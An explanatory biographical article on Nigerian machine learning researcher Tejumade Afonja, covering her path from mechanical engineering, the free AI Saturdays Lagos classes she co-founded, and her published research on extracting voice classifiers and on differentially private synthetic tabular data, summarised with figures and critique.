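# Tejumade Afonja: her career, free AI teaching in Lagos and research on data privacy

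## From mechanical engineering in Nigeria to doctoral research in Germany

Tejumade Afonja (Tẹjúmádé Àfọ̀njá in Yoruba spelling) is a Nigerian machine learning researcher and teacher. She is best known as a co-founder of AI Saturdays Lagos, a volunteer community that has taught artificial intelligence for free since 2018. She researches data privacy as a doctoral student at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a research institute in south-western Germany. Her first degree was in mechanical engineering, and she came to computing afterwards through online courses and software jobs.

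In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, programmers fit a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing it out rule by rule. The fitted program is called a model, and the examples are its training data. To build a model that recognises people by voice, for instance, engineers collect many recordings labelled with the speaker's name and adjust the numbers inside the model until it gives the right name for most of them. A well-fitted model also gives the right name for new recordings of the same people. Much of Afonja's work starts from weaknesses in this method. Models tend to do badly on people and accents missing from their training data, and their answers can leak information that their owners meant to keep private.

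### Programming after the degree

TechCabal's *My Life In Tech* (2019), a profile in the Nigerian site's series on African technology, describes Afonja as drawn to fields that seemed to belong to men and wanting to disprove the idea that men were better at them. She chose mechanical engineering as her first subject partly for that reason, but TechCabal reports that it soon bored her.

In her second year, Afonja accidentally walked into a class where students were discussing Curiosity, NASA's Mars rover. The question "Do machines really think?" stayed with her, she told Kliebenstein (2022) in *We will be at a disadvantage if we don’t build our skills*, an interview for CISPA's website. She described the rover's role in the same way in Tech Women Lagos' *Tejumade Afonja*, an interview of December 2018, and in AIhub's *DataLike* (2024). She did little to pursue this interest as a student because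 she believed that programming was for people studying computer science. She told Tech Women Lagos that she could have started earlier without this misconception.

She finished the degree in 2015. The Benchmark, a Nigerian news site, reports that she earned it at Ladoke Akintola University of Technology with first-class honours; in her own interviews, she mentions only the subject and the year. She then learned to program from online courses, some of which she did not finish, because she wanted to become a roboticist.

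She found work in software. At 2ilabs, the company behind products such as MoLearn and StayOn, she was a front-end engineer, building the parts of websites and applications that users see. By December 2018 she was an AI engineer at the Nigerian office of InstaDeep, a start-up that builds AI for businesses, where she built and tested models and added them to applications.

Her accounts of these years differ in detail. She told Kliebenstein that she worked as a software engineer throughout 2016 to 2019, on chatbots, websites, analytic dashboards and a conferencing app that protected its users' privacy. She told AIhub that she was briefly a web developer and then had a role "leading a team of engineers as an AI Engineer". In an undated interview with AI4D, a programme for AI in Africa, she used the title "AI software engineer". All of these could describe the same two jobs, though only the AIhub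 interview mentions leading a team. That interview also places the founding of AI Saturdays Lagos "upon completing" her degree, but about three years separated the two.

Afonja told TechCabal that her new title, "AI Engineer", felt out of her league for a while. When Sara Hooker, then at the research group Google Brain, introduced her to others as a researcher from Lagos, Afonja thought, "I do research, but I didn't feel like a researcher."

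While teaching with AI Saturdays Lagos, Afonja realised how little she knew as the group worked through the mathematics of machine learning, and she decided to take a master's degree in computer science. She was still in Lagos in August 2019, when a TechCabal reporter met her before a guest lecture at the University of Lagos. Later that year she moved to Germany to study at Saarland University.

### From a first lecture to a doctorate

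In her first semester, Afonja took a course on machine learning and cybersecurity with Mario Fritz, a professor at CISPA. When she first walked into the institute's building, she told herself that she would work there one day. At the end of the first lecture, she asked Fritz whether he would be interested in supervising her master's thesis. She told AIhub that she struggled for many months with a new culture and an unfamiliar field while still organising the Lagos classes from a distance.

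She joined Fritz's group as a research assistant after a summer internship in 2020. Her first task there was to generate synthetic genetic data, artificial records that resemble those of a real group of people while protecting their privacy. Her master's thesis was about how generative models, which produce new examples resembling their training data, can learn from tables with few rows. This is difficult because a model trained on only a few patients has little information to use when generating new ones.

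In December 2022 she had just completed her master's degree and was already talking about what she would do after her PhD. Fritz advises her doctorate too. According to her personal website, *Tẹjúmádé Àfọ̀njá*, her doctoral research is on how to generate and evaluate private synthetic tabular data, meaning artificial rows and columns that resemble a real table, with an emphasis on healthcare. She told Kliebenstein that she chose the field out of frustration. She argued that AI systems reflect and worsen society's biases, so researchers need tools that protect people from harm, formal proofs of how systems behave, and more realistic expectations of what AI can do.

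### Copying a model that recognises voices

Afonja began doing security research during the 2020 internship, when she worked remotely with Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian centre for AI research. She worked on model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries and training a second model on the answers. Companies often let customers query a model over the internet while keeping the model itself secret. Each answer reveals a little about how the model works, and with enough of them an attacker can build a working imitation without paying the original's development costs.

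Earlier research had shown this mainly for models that handle images and text. *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification* (Afonja, Bourtoule and colleagues, 2022) describes the first attempt on models that classify sound. Afonja is the first of five authors, which in machine learning usually means the main contributor, and Papernot is the last.

The team trained a victim model to identify speakers from LibriSpeech, a public collection of recorded speech. They then attacked it without using those recordings, querying it with a different public collection, VoxCeleb. A copy trained on the victim's answers to all 138,361 VoxCeleb recordings reached 64.80% accuracy on test recordings, while one trained on the answers to a subset of 19,160 reached only 38.78%. Varying the loudness of the recordings helped a little, bringing the best result to 69.02%, but shifting their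 pitch made the copy worse. Querying with pure noise reduced accuracy to zero, although earlier researchers had copied language models using strings of gibberish.

The method works on images but did poorly on voices. Afonja and colleagues traced much of the trouble to low coverage, meaning that few of the speakers in the victim model's training data appeared among its answers. They tested this with two sets of 19,160 recordings each, drawn from that training data. A copy trained on a set with all the speakers reached 80.06% accuracy, while one trained on a set with only 200 of them reached 37.58%. Since the two sets were the same size, the gap must come from the variety of voices. The victim model had learned features specific to the people in its training data, and an attacker whose queries never return half of those people learns little about how the model recognises them.

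To make up the missing variety, the team trained a generative model on VoxCeleb and used it to produce artificial recordings in bulk. They sent these to the victim model and trained the copy on a selection of its outputs. Quantity mattered more than realism. A fast generator with rather poor sound quality gave the best results because it could supply so many queries. With 3 million queries, the copy reached 84.41%.

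For that figure, the team assumed an attacker who knows the victim's design and training settings and holds a dataset similar in size and purpose to the original. Researchers often assume the worst case because defenders want to know how bad an attack can get. A less informed attacker would probably be less successful. The team makes no claim about models for other sounds, such as music or street noise.

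Afonja was concerned about systems that use a voice as a password. Someone who has a copy of such a system can take their time looking for an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model gets it wrong. She gave Kliebenstein the example of a recording of one person's voice that the system mistakes for someone else's, and said that the impact of a successful attack of this kind "would be insurmountable in real life". The 84.41% measures only the copying, which is the first half of such an attack. Impersonating a customer of a real voice-login service would take further steps, and the model copied here was a fairly simple research model.

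### A summer on crisis-line calls

In the summer of 2022, Afonja spent twelve weeks at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as a fellow of Data Science for Social Good, a programme that places teams of trainees with charities and public agencies. Her team worked for Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the United States' suicide prevention line. According to the DSSG Fellowship's *Improving the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline’s Service through Better Call Routing*, the line received around 2.4 million calls a year, and nearly 20% of them ended before the caller reached a counsellor, some after long waits while the system searched for a centre with one available.

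The team couldn't simply send each call to the centre with the shortest queue, because nobody could tell them how busy each of the network's roughly 200 separate centres was at a given moment. Northwestern Engineering's *Applying Technical Knowledge for Social Good* reports that they had three years of past calls without the callers' identities: the first six digits of the phone number, the centre that received the call, the waiting time, and whether anyone picked up. From these they built a model that predicted how likely a centre was to answer a particular call at a particular time. It did 20 percent better than a simple data-driven method. They then used its predictions in a simulator that could replay a batch of calls under different routing rules, and tested a handful of rules that the line's contracts with its centres would allow.

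The best of these raised the overall answer rate by one percent in preliminary results. Charles Cui, one of Afonja's three teammates, said this would mean helping 20,000 more people every year if Vibrant could confirm it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Making Meaningful Impact* went further, stating that the change "will ultimately save lives". The estimate came from a simulation, though, and at the end of the summer the team advised Vibrant to test the model on a small part of the network first. The published accounts credit the four fellows, Afonja, Cui, Paula Subías-Beltrán and Irene Tang, jointly and do not specify Afonja's contribution.

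### Recognition and present position

Intel was among the first companies to recognise Afonja's work in Lagos. She was an Intel Software Innovator for AI in Nigeria by December 2018, and Intel (2019) featured her as one in its highlights for April. Intel tended to sponsor her projects, although TechCabal notes that it paid by reimbursement after each project ended.

Afonja became a Google Generation Scholar in 2020, according to a biography from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets. Google (2018) described the scholarship under its earlier name, Women Techmakers. It offered students money for their studies and an invitation to an annual retreat, and aimed to encourage women to excel in computing. The Lacuna Fund also appointed Afonja to its 2022 advisory panel on climate and health, whose members identify gaps in the available data, refine the calls for proposals and choose which proposals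 to fund. The Society for AI Advancement placed her among its "Top 40 AI Achievers" in 2024, according to the news site The Benchmark, which is the only source for this honour.

From 2019 to 2021 she also co-organised Machine Learning for the Developing World, a workshop at the large annual conference NeurIPS, and she led the workshop in 2020. She has been involved since 2019 with the Deep Learning Indaba, a charity that works to strengthen African AI, and was one of the general chairs of its 2025 meeting.

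Afonja still appears to be working on her doctorate. Her undated CISPA staff page lists her as a PhD student, with publications up to 2025. The Saarbrücken Graduate School of Computer Science's *PhD Thesis Defenses* lists public examinations from January to 10 December 2026, but not hers. It does include two of Fritz's other students. One of them, Zhixiong Zhuang, defended a thesis in February on stealing AI models, the subject of Afonja's internship six years earlier. Afonja told Kliebenstein in 2022 that after her PhD she hoped to become a research scientist and keep working where privacy, security and machine learning meet.

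## How AI Saturdays Lagos teaches machine learning for free

On 6 January 2018, Afonja and a fellow engineer, Oluwafemi (Femi) Azeez, began offering free classes in Lagos as the local chapter of AI Saturdays, a volunteer programme in which people met every Saturday to work through free online university courses. Nurture.AI coordinated the programme worldwide. TRI AI's *AI Saturdays (AI6)*, a page by the non-profit that now runs the Lagos classes, reports that the programme had more than 5,000 participants in over 50 cities by 2018.

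The founders wanted to remove the obstacles that kept Nigerians out of the field, which The Benchmark lists as high costs, limited institutional support and few clear routes for people teaching themselves. Free online courses address only the cost. Someone studying alone still has to work out what to learn next and has nobody to ask when a step makes no sense. A chapter gave students a timetable and people to study with. Azeez told TechCabal that the Lagos group felt some urgency to start in time with the global calendar. Since many chapters followed the same curriculum, a student who got stuck could easily find help in the programme's online chat channels.

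The first cohort, or run of the course, was more of a study group than a school. Its members split into five teams, and each team studied one software library for deep learning (machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks) and published an article about it. Kenechi Dukor, who was on the team that studied Theano, later taught in several cohorts and became a co-founder of the non-profit.

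### From admission to certificate

In 2019 anyone could join at any point in the 16 weeks, even with no previous knowledge of the subject. By then the students had asked for two separate classes, one on machine learning for beginners and one on deep learning for more advanced students. Afonja told AI4D in April 2019 that the group ran two cohorts a year and that a class might follow an existing course, such as Andrew Ng's introduction to machine learning or Stanford University's course on computer vision.

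She told Kliebenstein in 2022 that on a typical Saturday, a volunteer taught theory from ten until noon, and the students tried out the same ideas on a computer from one until three. Many of the students were finishing their first degrees. Others were graduate students, or people with jobs who wanted to move into machine learning.

The best record of a whole cohort is the guide AI Saturdays Lagos wrote for its eighth cohort, which ran from August to December 2023. The cohort lasted 20 Saturdays, with 17 lectures, two Saturdays off and a final day of presentations. The organisers drew mainly on courses from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, but let instructors choose other material.

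Students began with the programming language Python, then learned to collect data from websites, store them in databases and plot them. Next they studied matrix algebra. About halfway through the course, they began fitting machine learning models, starting with straight lines and working up to neural networks in the last lecture.

Afonja taught two of the lectures. One was on overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The usual check is cross-validation, which involves holding back part of the data, fitting the model to the rest and testing it on the part held back, then repeating the process with a different part. Her other lecture was on naive Bayes, a simple method that she applied to spam. The program counts how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, then combines those frequencies to estimate which kind a new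 message is more likely to be. The method is called "naive" because it wrongly treats the words as independent of one another.

Alongside the lectures, the organisers set five assignments and planned ten practical sessions, one of which they cancelled for technical reasons. Every student also had to complete a project, alone or in a group, with a volunteer mentor. The groups took the names of African leaders such as Sankara, Maathai and Mandela. Their project topics included air quality, diabetes risk and hotel reviews. Afonja mentored two students who worked alone, one of whom worked on turning Nigerian Sign Language into speech.

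To get a certificate, a student had to attend about 60% of the lectures and 60% of the practicals, score at least 30% on the assignments and take full part in the project. In the guide, this is a "certificate of participation", a fair name given the low pass mark. The requirements were still stricter than those the worldwide programme first set, which were two written summaries of research papers.

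### From nine-hour days to a two-hour call

The Saturday classes were much longer at first. In 2019 they lasted at least nine hours, according to TechCabal, so the organisers had to find refreshments and an internet connection as well as a hall. Afonja remembers 40 to 100 students in the room. Because of the pandemic, the organisers then moved the classes online and began to stream them and leave the recordings on YouTube for anyone to watch.

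The course changed again in 2025, when the organisers used those recordings to run the ninth cohort as a flipped classroom, in which students watch the lectures at home and use the time together for questions. The cohort ran from 26 July to 1 November. Every Sunday, AI Saturdays Lagos emailed students the week's exercises and videos, which were mostly lectures from the eighth cohort. Students handed in an assessment by nine the next Saturday morning and joined a two-hour video call at ten. After ten weeks, they worked on team projects for the rest of the course. TRI AI's *Cohort 9* lists ten projects, including a map of likely flooding in the city of Ibadan and a model of cholera risk in Kenya and Nigeria. Afonja co-led the cohort with Jesuyanmife Egbewale, its lead organiser.

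This format is much less work for the volunteers, who no longer have to give 17 new lectures, and it lets people far from Lagos take part. It is probably harder for the students, who have to keep up by themselves during the week and each need a connection good enough for video, which the organisers used to provide in the hall. Entry has also become slightly more restrictive, since students in the ninth cohort were expected to know basic Python, although the first week included a refresher.

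The tenth cohort was due to run for sixteen weeks from 31 May 2026, partly in person and partly online. Applications closed on 17 May, and accepted learners paid nothing. TRI AI's *Cohort 10* describes a partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose course on the foundations of AI research replaced the community's usual curriculum. Students were to build and adjust small language models, programs that learn to predict text. The group had used other organisations' courses before, but this time it was partnering with the organisation that made the course.

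### Who paid for it

While AI Saturdays Lagos met in person, the largest regular expense of its free classes was the room. For the third cohort, which began on 19 January 2019, the organisers found a venue with two classrooms for $534 per Saturday but had no money to pay for it. In a crowdfunding appeal, *Help AI6Lagos Democratize AI Education*, the group asked the public for $8,000 to teach about 180 students a week for 16 weeks. That is about $3 per student per Saturday, with no pay for the teachers.

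Companies also helped, though most covered only part of what was needed. TechCabal credits Facebook Developer Circle, a network sponsored by Facebook, with providing the university space for the first three cohorts. This seems inconsistent with the appeal, unless the sponsorship for the third cohort came through after the course had started. Google paid for the group's classes alongside DevFest Lagos, a developers' conference, in November 2018. InstaDeep, Afonja's employer, also contributed. For the fourth cohort, Afonja negotiated a reduced fee for a hall at the University of Lagos. Intel paid in arrears, so someone had to cover the expenses first.

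Afonja told AI4D that for communities like hers, funding was "a very, very big struggle". The patchwork of funding in Lagos suggests why. A free course earns nothing from students and has bills every week, while sponsors tend to pay for an event or a single cohort. When AI4D asked what she would do with unlimited means, she first said she would raise a fund and share it among similar communities so each could build its own teaching. Online classes have since removed the cost of the hall, but the organisers were still asking for donations in 2023.

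### What the attendance figures show

TechCabal reported in October 2019 that each of the first three cohorts had at least a hundred participants. Afonja estimated that about 60% of them stayed, but she admitted that the team had done a poor job of tracking attendance. It is also unclear what total the 60% refers to, since people could walk in at any point in the 16 weeks. For the fourth cohort, Afonja and Dukor built an app that registered students with a QR code.

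Later totals raise a similar problem. According to the guide to the seventh cohort, whose dates fit September 2021 to January 2022, AI Saturdays Lagos had offered classes to more than 600 Nigerians over six cohorts. The eighth cohort's guide gives a total of more than 1,000 over seven. If both figures are about right, the seventh cohort added some 400 people. Yet TRI AI's *Cohort 7* lists only five project teams. The eighth cohort's guide names about 75 students in its project groups, and three of those groups have no project title. So the 1,000 probably counts everyone who signed up or came to some classes, and far fewer people are likely to have finished.

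TRI AI's *Cohort archive* doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out the eighth cohort, the best documented one, and lists detailed records of the second and sixth as still to come. TRI AI's overview dates the fourth cohort to 2021, although a TechCabal reporter visited it in August 2019. The older documents are more reliable here because the organisers and reporters wrote them at the time. They also show that the group slowed down. It started four cohorts in its first two years, but only four more since the sixth, which took applications in September 2020.

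None of these figures measures what people learned. TRI AI reports that former students have gone on to doctoral programmes, research posts and engineering jobs, but it gives no numbers, and people who join a demanding course on their Saturdays might have done well anyway. Members' work is firmer evidence. Two projects from the group's research track won grants in 2020, out of 109 submissions from across Africa. Members also built ChowNet, a set of Nigerian food pictures, and a collection of Nigerian-accented speech. Several people from the first cohort were still teaching five years later, which suggests they got something out of it.

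### Women in the classes

TechCabal's reporter counted 13 women among more than 70 people at the end of a guest lecture in August 2019. Three of the ten organisers were women. "I know it is a problem," Afonja said. In 2022 she told Kliebenstein that women had made up "maybe 30%" of recent classes. That would be a clear improvement, but the trend is uncertain because the first figure is a headcount at a single lecture and the second is a guess from memory.

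Afonja doesn't think a shortage of capable women causes the gender imbalance. She told Kliebenstein that reaching balance "takes time and intention". According to TechCabal's profile, much of the problem comes from what girls learn in childhood about suitable roles, and from classes in which men speak up more readily while women wonder whether they belong. Afonja said she had faced that doubt too. For this reason, she pays more attention to the women in her classes. She also speaks warmly of She Code Africa, a non-profit with thousands of members that supports African women in technology.

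She was less sure about quotas. She and Azeez had discussed capping admissions when they started but decided against it, reasoning that a 16-week course would filter people by itself. By late 2019 they had not decided whether to keep admission open-ended for the next cohort, and they were looking for ways to get more women to enrol. The later course guides mention no quota, and TRI AI now says only that it particularly welcomes applicants from under-represented groups. With self-selection, the people who drop out may be the ones who already feel out of place. At the 2019 lecture, the reporter noticed women coming and going throughout the class.

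Afonja told Kliebenstein that she would not consider the share of women high enough until there was gender balance, and that she wanted more women winning Nobel prizes and making decisions. She added that balance does not mean shutting out either gender.

### Beyond Lagos

In 2021 the organisers registered a non-profit, Artificial Intelligence Teaching Research and Innovation for Africa (TRI AI), to extend the classes across the continent. The classes are now called TRI AI Saturdays. TRI AI's *An organisation advancing AI in Africa* lists Afonja as co-founder and Director of Programmes, Azeez as co-founder and Director of Research and Innovation, and a mostly volunteer staff.

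In December 2020, Afonja led Machine Learning for the Developing World, a NeurIPS workshop on resilience in the wake of the coronavirus. In *Machine Learning for the Developing World (ML4D)*, Afonja, Klemmer and colleagues (2020) asked participants to build tools that anticipate problems instead of only reacting to existing ones. One talk described a system that finds volunteer translators for displaced people. It matched 82% of requests, with a median response time of 59 seconds. The organisers also set aside time to discuss the dangers of naive "tech solutionism", including mass surveillance and deeper inequality. Afonja chaired the workshop's steering committee the following year.

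Afonja's largest role so far was as a general chair of the Deep Learning Indaba's 2025 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, which about 1,000 people from 43 African countries attended. The Deep Learning Indaba lists Pierrette Mahoro Mastel and Bruno Ssekiwere as her fellow chairs. The three also chaired the programme committee, which covers keynotes, workshops and tutorials. Afonja had run the Indaba's applications and selections committee in 2023.

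### Why she wants Africans to build AI

Afonja's reasons for this work have changed little since 2019. She believes that Africa has plenty of talent and that a strict curriculum can turn it into skill. She also argues that some problems are native to the continent and that only Africans can solve them. As an example of what can go right, she told Kliebenstein about Ubenwa, an African company that uses AI to detect whether a newborn is suffering from asphyxia, a common cause of death. But she also said that many language models do poorly in African languages because their training data contain so little of them. She concludes that Africans will be at a disadvantage if they don't learn to build these tools.

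In the TechCabal profile, someone identified only as Ogueji makes a harsher version of the argument, saying that AI will be "one of the key drivers of inequality". Ogueji added that most machine learning datasets are not African.

Afonja has become more explicit about what AI can't do. In *Building Africa's AI Future Together*, an essay written after the Kigali meeting, Afonja (2025) calls AI an important tool but no "magic fix", since it won't end corruption or repair broken systems. She suggests more modest uses, such as a chatbot that tells voters in their own language where to vote, or forecasts for farmers and hospitals. She wants Africans to be the "shapers and owners" of the technology.

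The examples make a good case for local knowledge, but they don't support a claim as strong as "only Africans." A foreign company could gather Yoruba text, though few have tried. It is also unclear whether people trained in Lagos will build things there. The Benchmark reports that many participants found technical jobs or went abroad for further study, as Afonja did. She has kept teaching the Lagos classes from Germany, and TRI AI says that many former students come back as mentors.

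## Research on synthetic data that protect privacy

A hospital's records could help researchers elsewhere work out who is at risk of a disease or which drug suits which patient, but sharing patients' records puts their privacy at risk. *Towards Biologically Plausible and Private Gene Expression Data Generation* (Chen, Kerkouche and colleagues, 2024), which Afonja co-wrote, gives the example of an insurer that raises the premiums of someone predisposed to a serious illness. Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because a rare combination of age, postcode and job can identify a person.

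Synthetic tabular data may let the hospital share data while protecting patients' privacy. The hospital fits a generative model to its real table, uses the model to produce new rows, and shares only those. Researchers can then analyse the artificial table with the same software they would use on the original.

The artificial rows can still reveal information about real people. A generative model may memorise some of its training data and reproduce them exactly or almost exactly, and patients with unusual records are the most exposed. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) therefore conclude in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that synthetic data are not anonymous without further protection. One threat they describe is the membership inference attack, in which an attacker who already has someone's record tries to tell whether it was in the training data. The attacker trains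 stand-in models with and without that record, then checks which of them the hospital's model resembles more. If everyone in the training data has leukaemia, learning that the record was included reveals that person's diagnosis.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one person's record can change what a computation outputs. Let M be a computation that involves chance, such as training a generative model, and let D and D′ be two tables that differ by one person's record. M satisfies DP if, for every set S of possible outputs,

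Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The small allowance for failure is δ, which is 0.00001 in Afonja's experiments. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. Suppose an insurer studies the hospital's model, and the chance that it raises a patient's premium would be 10% if that patient's record were missing from the table. Including the record can raise that chance to at most about 27.2%. The factor grows to about 148 at ε = 5 and over 22,000 at ε = 10, where the formula by itself guarantees very little.

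Developers often meet this limit with a training method called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of records and works out how to adjust the model's numbers to fit them better. DP-SGD works out a separate adjustment for each record, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total before changing the model. The size limit stops an unusual patient from having a large effect on the model, and the noise hides the effect that remains. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, but after training, the hospital can generate any number of rows without using more.

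The noise lowers the quality of the synthetic data, which researchers measure by utility and fidelity. Utility is how well a model trained on synthetic data performs on real data. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data match the statistics of the real data, such as the share of patients in each age group or the correlation between two columns.

A common measure of utility is the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. If P is the share of flagged cases that are correct and R is the share of true cases that the model finds, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Afonja reports it on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 is more informative than accuracy when one answer is much more common than the other. In Adult, a table of American incomes often used in this research, about 76% of people earn $50,000 or less. A model that predicts a low income for everyone is therefore 76% accurate, but its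 F1 score for high earners is zero.

### Generating data from small tables

In *MargCTGAN* (2023), Afonja, her CISPA colleague Dingfan Chen and Fritz took up the subject of Afonja's master's thesis. They started from CTGAN, a popular generative adversarial network (GAN) for producing tables. One neural network makes artificial rows while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. CTGAN does well on large tables, but its utility falls sharply on small ones.

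The team gave the generator an additional target. They first apply principal component analysis, which replaces a table's columns with the same number of new columns that are uncorrelated with each other. If age and years of employment rise together, for instance, one new column might capture what they share and another the difference between them. The team then adds a loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce, for any mismatch in the new columns' means and standard deviations:

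added loss = ‖mean(real) − mean(generated)‖ + ‖SD(real) − SD(generated)‖

An earlier generator, TableGAN, matched similar statistics without removing the correlations first. The team suspects that removing them helps because it lets the generator match each column independently.

They tested the method on four tables covering incomes, a census, online news articles and hospital stays in Texas. They trained generators on samples of each table, from 40 rows up to the whole table. CTGAN's utility dropped most at around 640 rows, with a relative error of up to 57%. MargCTGAN did better than CTGAN throughout, most clearly on small samples, though the two were close on full tables. MargCTGAN also reproduced the distribution of numerical columns better.

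Another generator, TVAE, usually had higher utility than either, but its synthetic rows were so close to real ones that the team thought it might be copying its training data.

MargCTGAN does not guarantee differential privacy. Afonja and colleagues took the moderate distance between its synthetic records and real ones as a sign that it balances realism and privacy well, but Ganev and De Cristofaro reject this kind of evidence. Such distances describe the typical record, so a generator can pass a distance test and still leak the unusual records of the people most at risk.

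### Gene data that lost their biology

The 2024 study gave DP generators a harder test, using gene expression data, which record how active each gene is in a patient's cells. Afonja is one of its three equal first authors, with Chen and Marie Oestreich of the German Center for Neurodegenerative Diseases. The table had 1,181 samples from healthy people and people with one of four types of leukaemia or another disease. The team reduced more than 12,000 genes to 958 that represent the rest, which is still far more columns than the usual test tables have.

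They compared five methods:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each sample into a few numbers and learns to rebuild it.
- A GAN works as described above.
- RON-Gauss fits a bell-shaped distribution to a simplified version of the data.
- Private-PGM and PrivSyn count how often values occur, alone and together with each disease label, then generate rows that agree with the counts.

The team ran each method without DP and with ε from 5 to 100. Below 5, none gave reasonable results.

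Most methods did well on the usual test of utility. Even at ε = 5, classifiers trained on data from RON-Gauss, Private-PGM and PrivSyn lost less than 7.4% of the accuracy achieved with real data. But biologists also use such data to find which genes become more or less active in a disease, and which genes rise and fall in activity together because they have related functions. No method preserved these patterns under DP. Without DP, the VAE recovered about 75% of the genes that differ between diseases, but at ε = 100 it recovered only about half. Private-PGM recovered more of them at stricter privacy settings, but its false positive rate rose to around 35%. Under DP, four of the five methods produced no strong links between genes, and most of the links the VAE produced were false.

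Accuracy could stay high partly because two classes hold nearly all of the 1,181 samples. Acute myeloid leukaemia accounts for 508 and the mixed "Other" class for 634, while the three remaining leukaemias have 12, 13 and 14. A classifier that separated the two large classes and never recognised the other three would be right 96.7% of the time. The small classes were also the first to lose their characteristic gene patterns as the privacy budget shrank, which would barely affect overall accuracy.

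The team also ran membership inference attacks on the VAE, the best generator overall, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without DP, an attacker with full access to the model scored 0.949, and one who could only query it scored 0.614. At ε = 100, both fell to about 0.52. This is surprising because the formal guarantee at that budget is practically empty (e^100 has 44 digits). A little noise defeated these attacks, but a better attack might still succeed, and Chen and colleagues do not consider such a large budget strictly private.

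They also made the task easier for the generators by taking the class proportions and the statistics for rescaling the genes from the real table without DP, which is common in research. A hospital would have to protect these too, and with so few samples that could make the synthetic data considerably worse.

### Teaching a language model the format first

In *DP-2Stage*, Afonja, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to generate synthetic tables that protect privacy using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each table row is first turned into text, such as "age is 32, sex is female, income is >50k", a step called serialisation. The model learns to predict this text piece by piece and can then write new rows. Other researchers had already shown that this works well without differential privacy (DP).

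Training GPT-2 directly with DP-SGD gave poor results. In the example row, only "32", "female" and ">50k" describe a person. The column names, the word "is" and the commas are the same in every row, but DP-SGD adds noise to what the model learns about them too. The model therefore uses part of its privacy budget to learn the table's layout. It can still get the layout wrong, as when it wrote "relationship is Ad-serv-spouse".

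Afonja and her co-authors divided the training into two stages. In the first, the model learns the layout by training without DP on a stand-in table, which uses none of the budget. They tried two kinds of stand-in. One was an unrelated public table, such as airline passengers' satisfaction ratings when the private table held incomes. The other had the same columns as the private table, filled with random values from each column's range or list of categories.

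In the second stage, the model trains on the private table with DP-SGD and a weighted loss:

loss = 0.65 × (error on values) + 0.35 × (error on column names and filler)

Values such as "32" therefore count almost twice as much as the layout. The team also kept the columns in a fixed order. Earlier researchers had shuffled them, which generally helps without DP but tends to lower utility with it.

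The table below gives F1 scores at ε = 1 for Adult, the airline ratings and the Texas hospital data. DP-CTGAN is CTGAN with DP training, and AIM is a 2022 method that builds rows from noisy counts. Where a cell has two scores, each comes from using a different public table in the first stage.

| Method | Adult | Airline | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, direct DP training | 27.8 | 60.5 | 55.4 |
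| DP-2Stage, random values first | 21.2 | 68.5 | 23.5 |
| DP-2Stage, public table first | 30.4 / 31.6 | 55.2 / 52.5 | 74.8 / 74.3 |
| DP-CTGAN | 42.2 | 67.1 | 63.9 |
| AIM | 59.6 | 77.3 | 84.5 |

Afonja and colleagues report that two-stage training improves F1 by 12–25% over direct DP training. This range matches the results if the best first-stage data is used for each table and the gain is divided by the new score. On Texas, F1 rises from 55.4 to 74.8, a gain of 35% over the old score. On Adult, it rises by only 3.8 points. Each Adult score is an average over two classifiers, whose individual results typically varied by 5 to 7 points between runs. DP-CTGAN also did better on Adult than every version of DP-2Stage.

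Some choices of first-stage data made the results worse. Random values lowered the Texas score to 23.5, and both public tables lowered the airline score. A hospital would have to choose without knowing which option suits its data, because comparing them on the private table would use up some of the privacy budget.

AIM had the highest F1 on all three tables. On Texas it slightly beat GPT-2 trained without privacy protection, which scored 83.9. The language model had higher fidelity on the airline data, most of whose columns are numerical. The distributions of its columns overlapped with the real ones by up to 92.5%, compared with 68.1% for AIM.

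The random-value version also has a privacy problem because it takes the ranges and categories from the private table without DP. The highest age in a hospital's table, for example, may belong to a single patient. The team acknowledges that this weakens the guarantee and suggests using a small part of the privacy budget for noisy ranges instead. The team also reports that this version generates data up to 21 times faster, but the large speed-up appears only with shuffled columns. With the fixed column order the team prefers, every version took 10 or 11 minutes to generate a table the size of Adult.

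### Language models since GPT-2

The team did not try larger models because of the cost. Later research suggests that language models still perform worse than older methods on ordinary tables. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, reviews a similar two-stage method that Toan Tran and Li Xiong developed at about the same time as DP-2Stage. Their method had higher utility than methods based on noisy statistics in only 3 of 10 cases, and the comparison left out AIM. The guide still describes this result as a hint of potential.

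Tran and Xiong have since helped develop a method that uses no language model. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Tran, Backurs and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts from random rows and alters them repeatedly. In each round, the program matches every real record to the most similar artificial row, adds noise to each row's total number of matches, and keeps the rows with the highest totals. The method was up to 10% more accurate than AIM and ran 28 times faster. The researchers think language models have narrowed the gap with methods based on noisy counts but not closed it.

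Tran and colleagues also point out that simple classifiers do almost as well on Adult as complex ones, typically within 1%, so the dataset mostly tests whether a generator reproduces simple relationships. Methods such as AIM measure exactly those relationships, so AIM's large lead over DP-2Stage on Adult might shrink on a table with more complex patterns.

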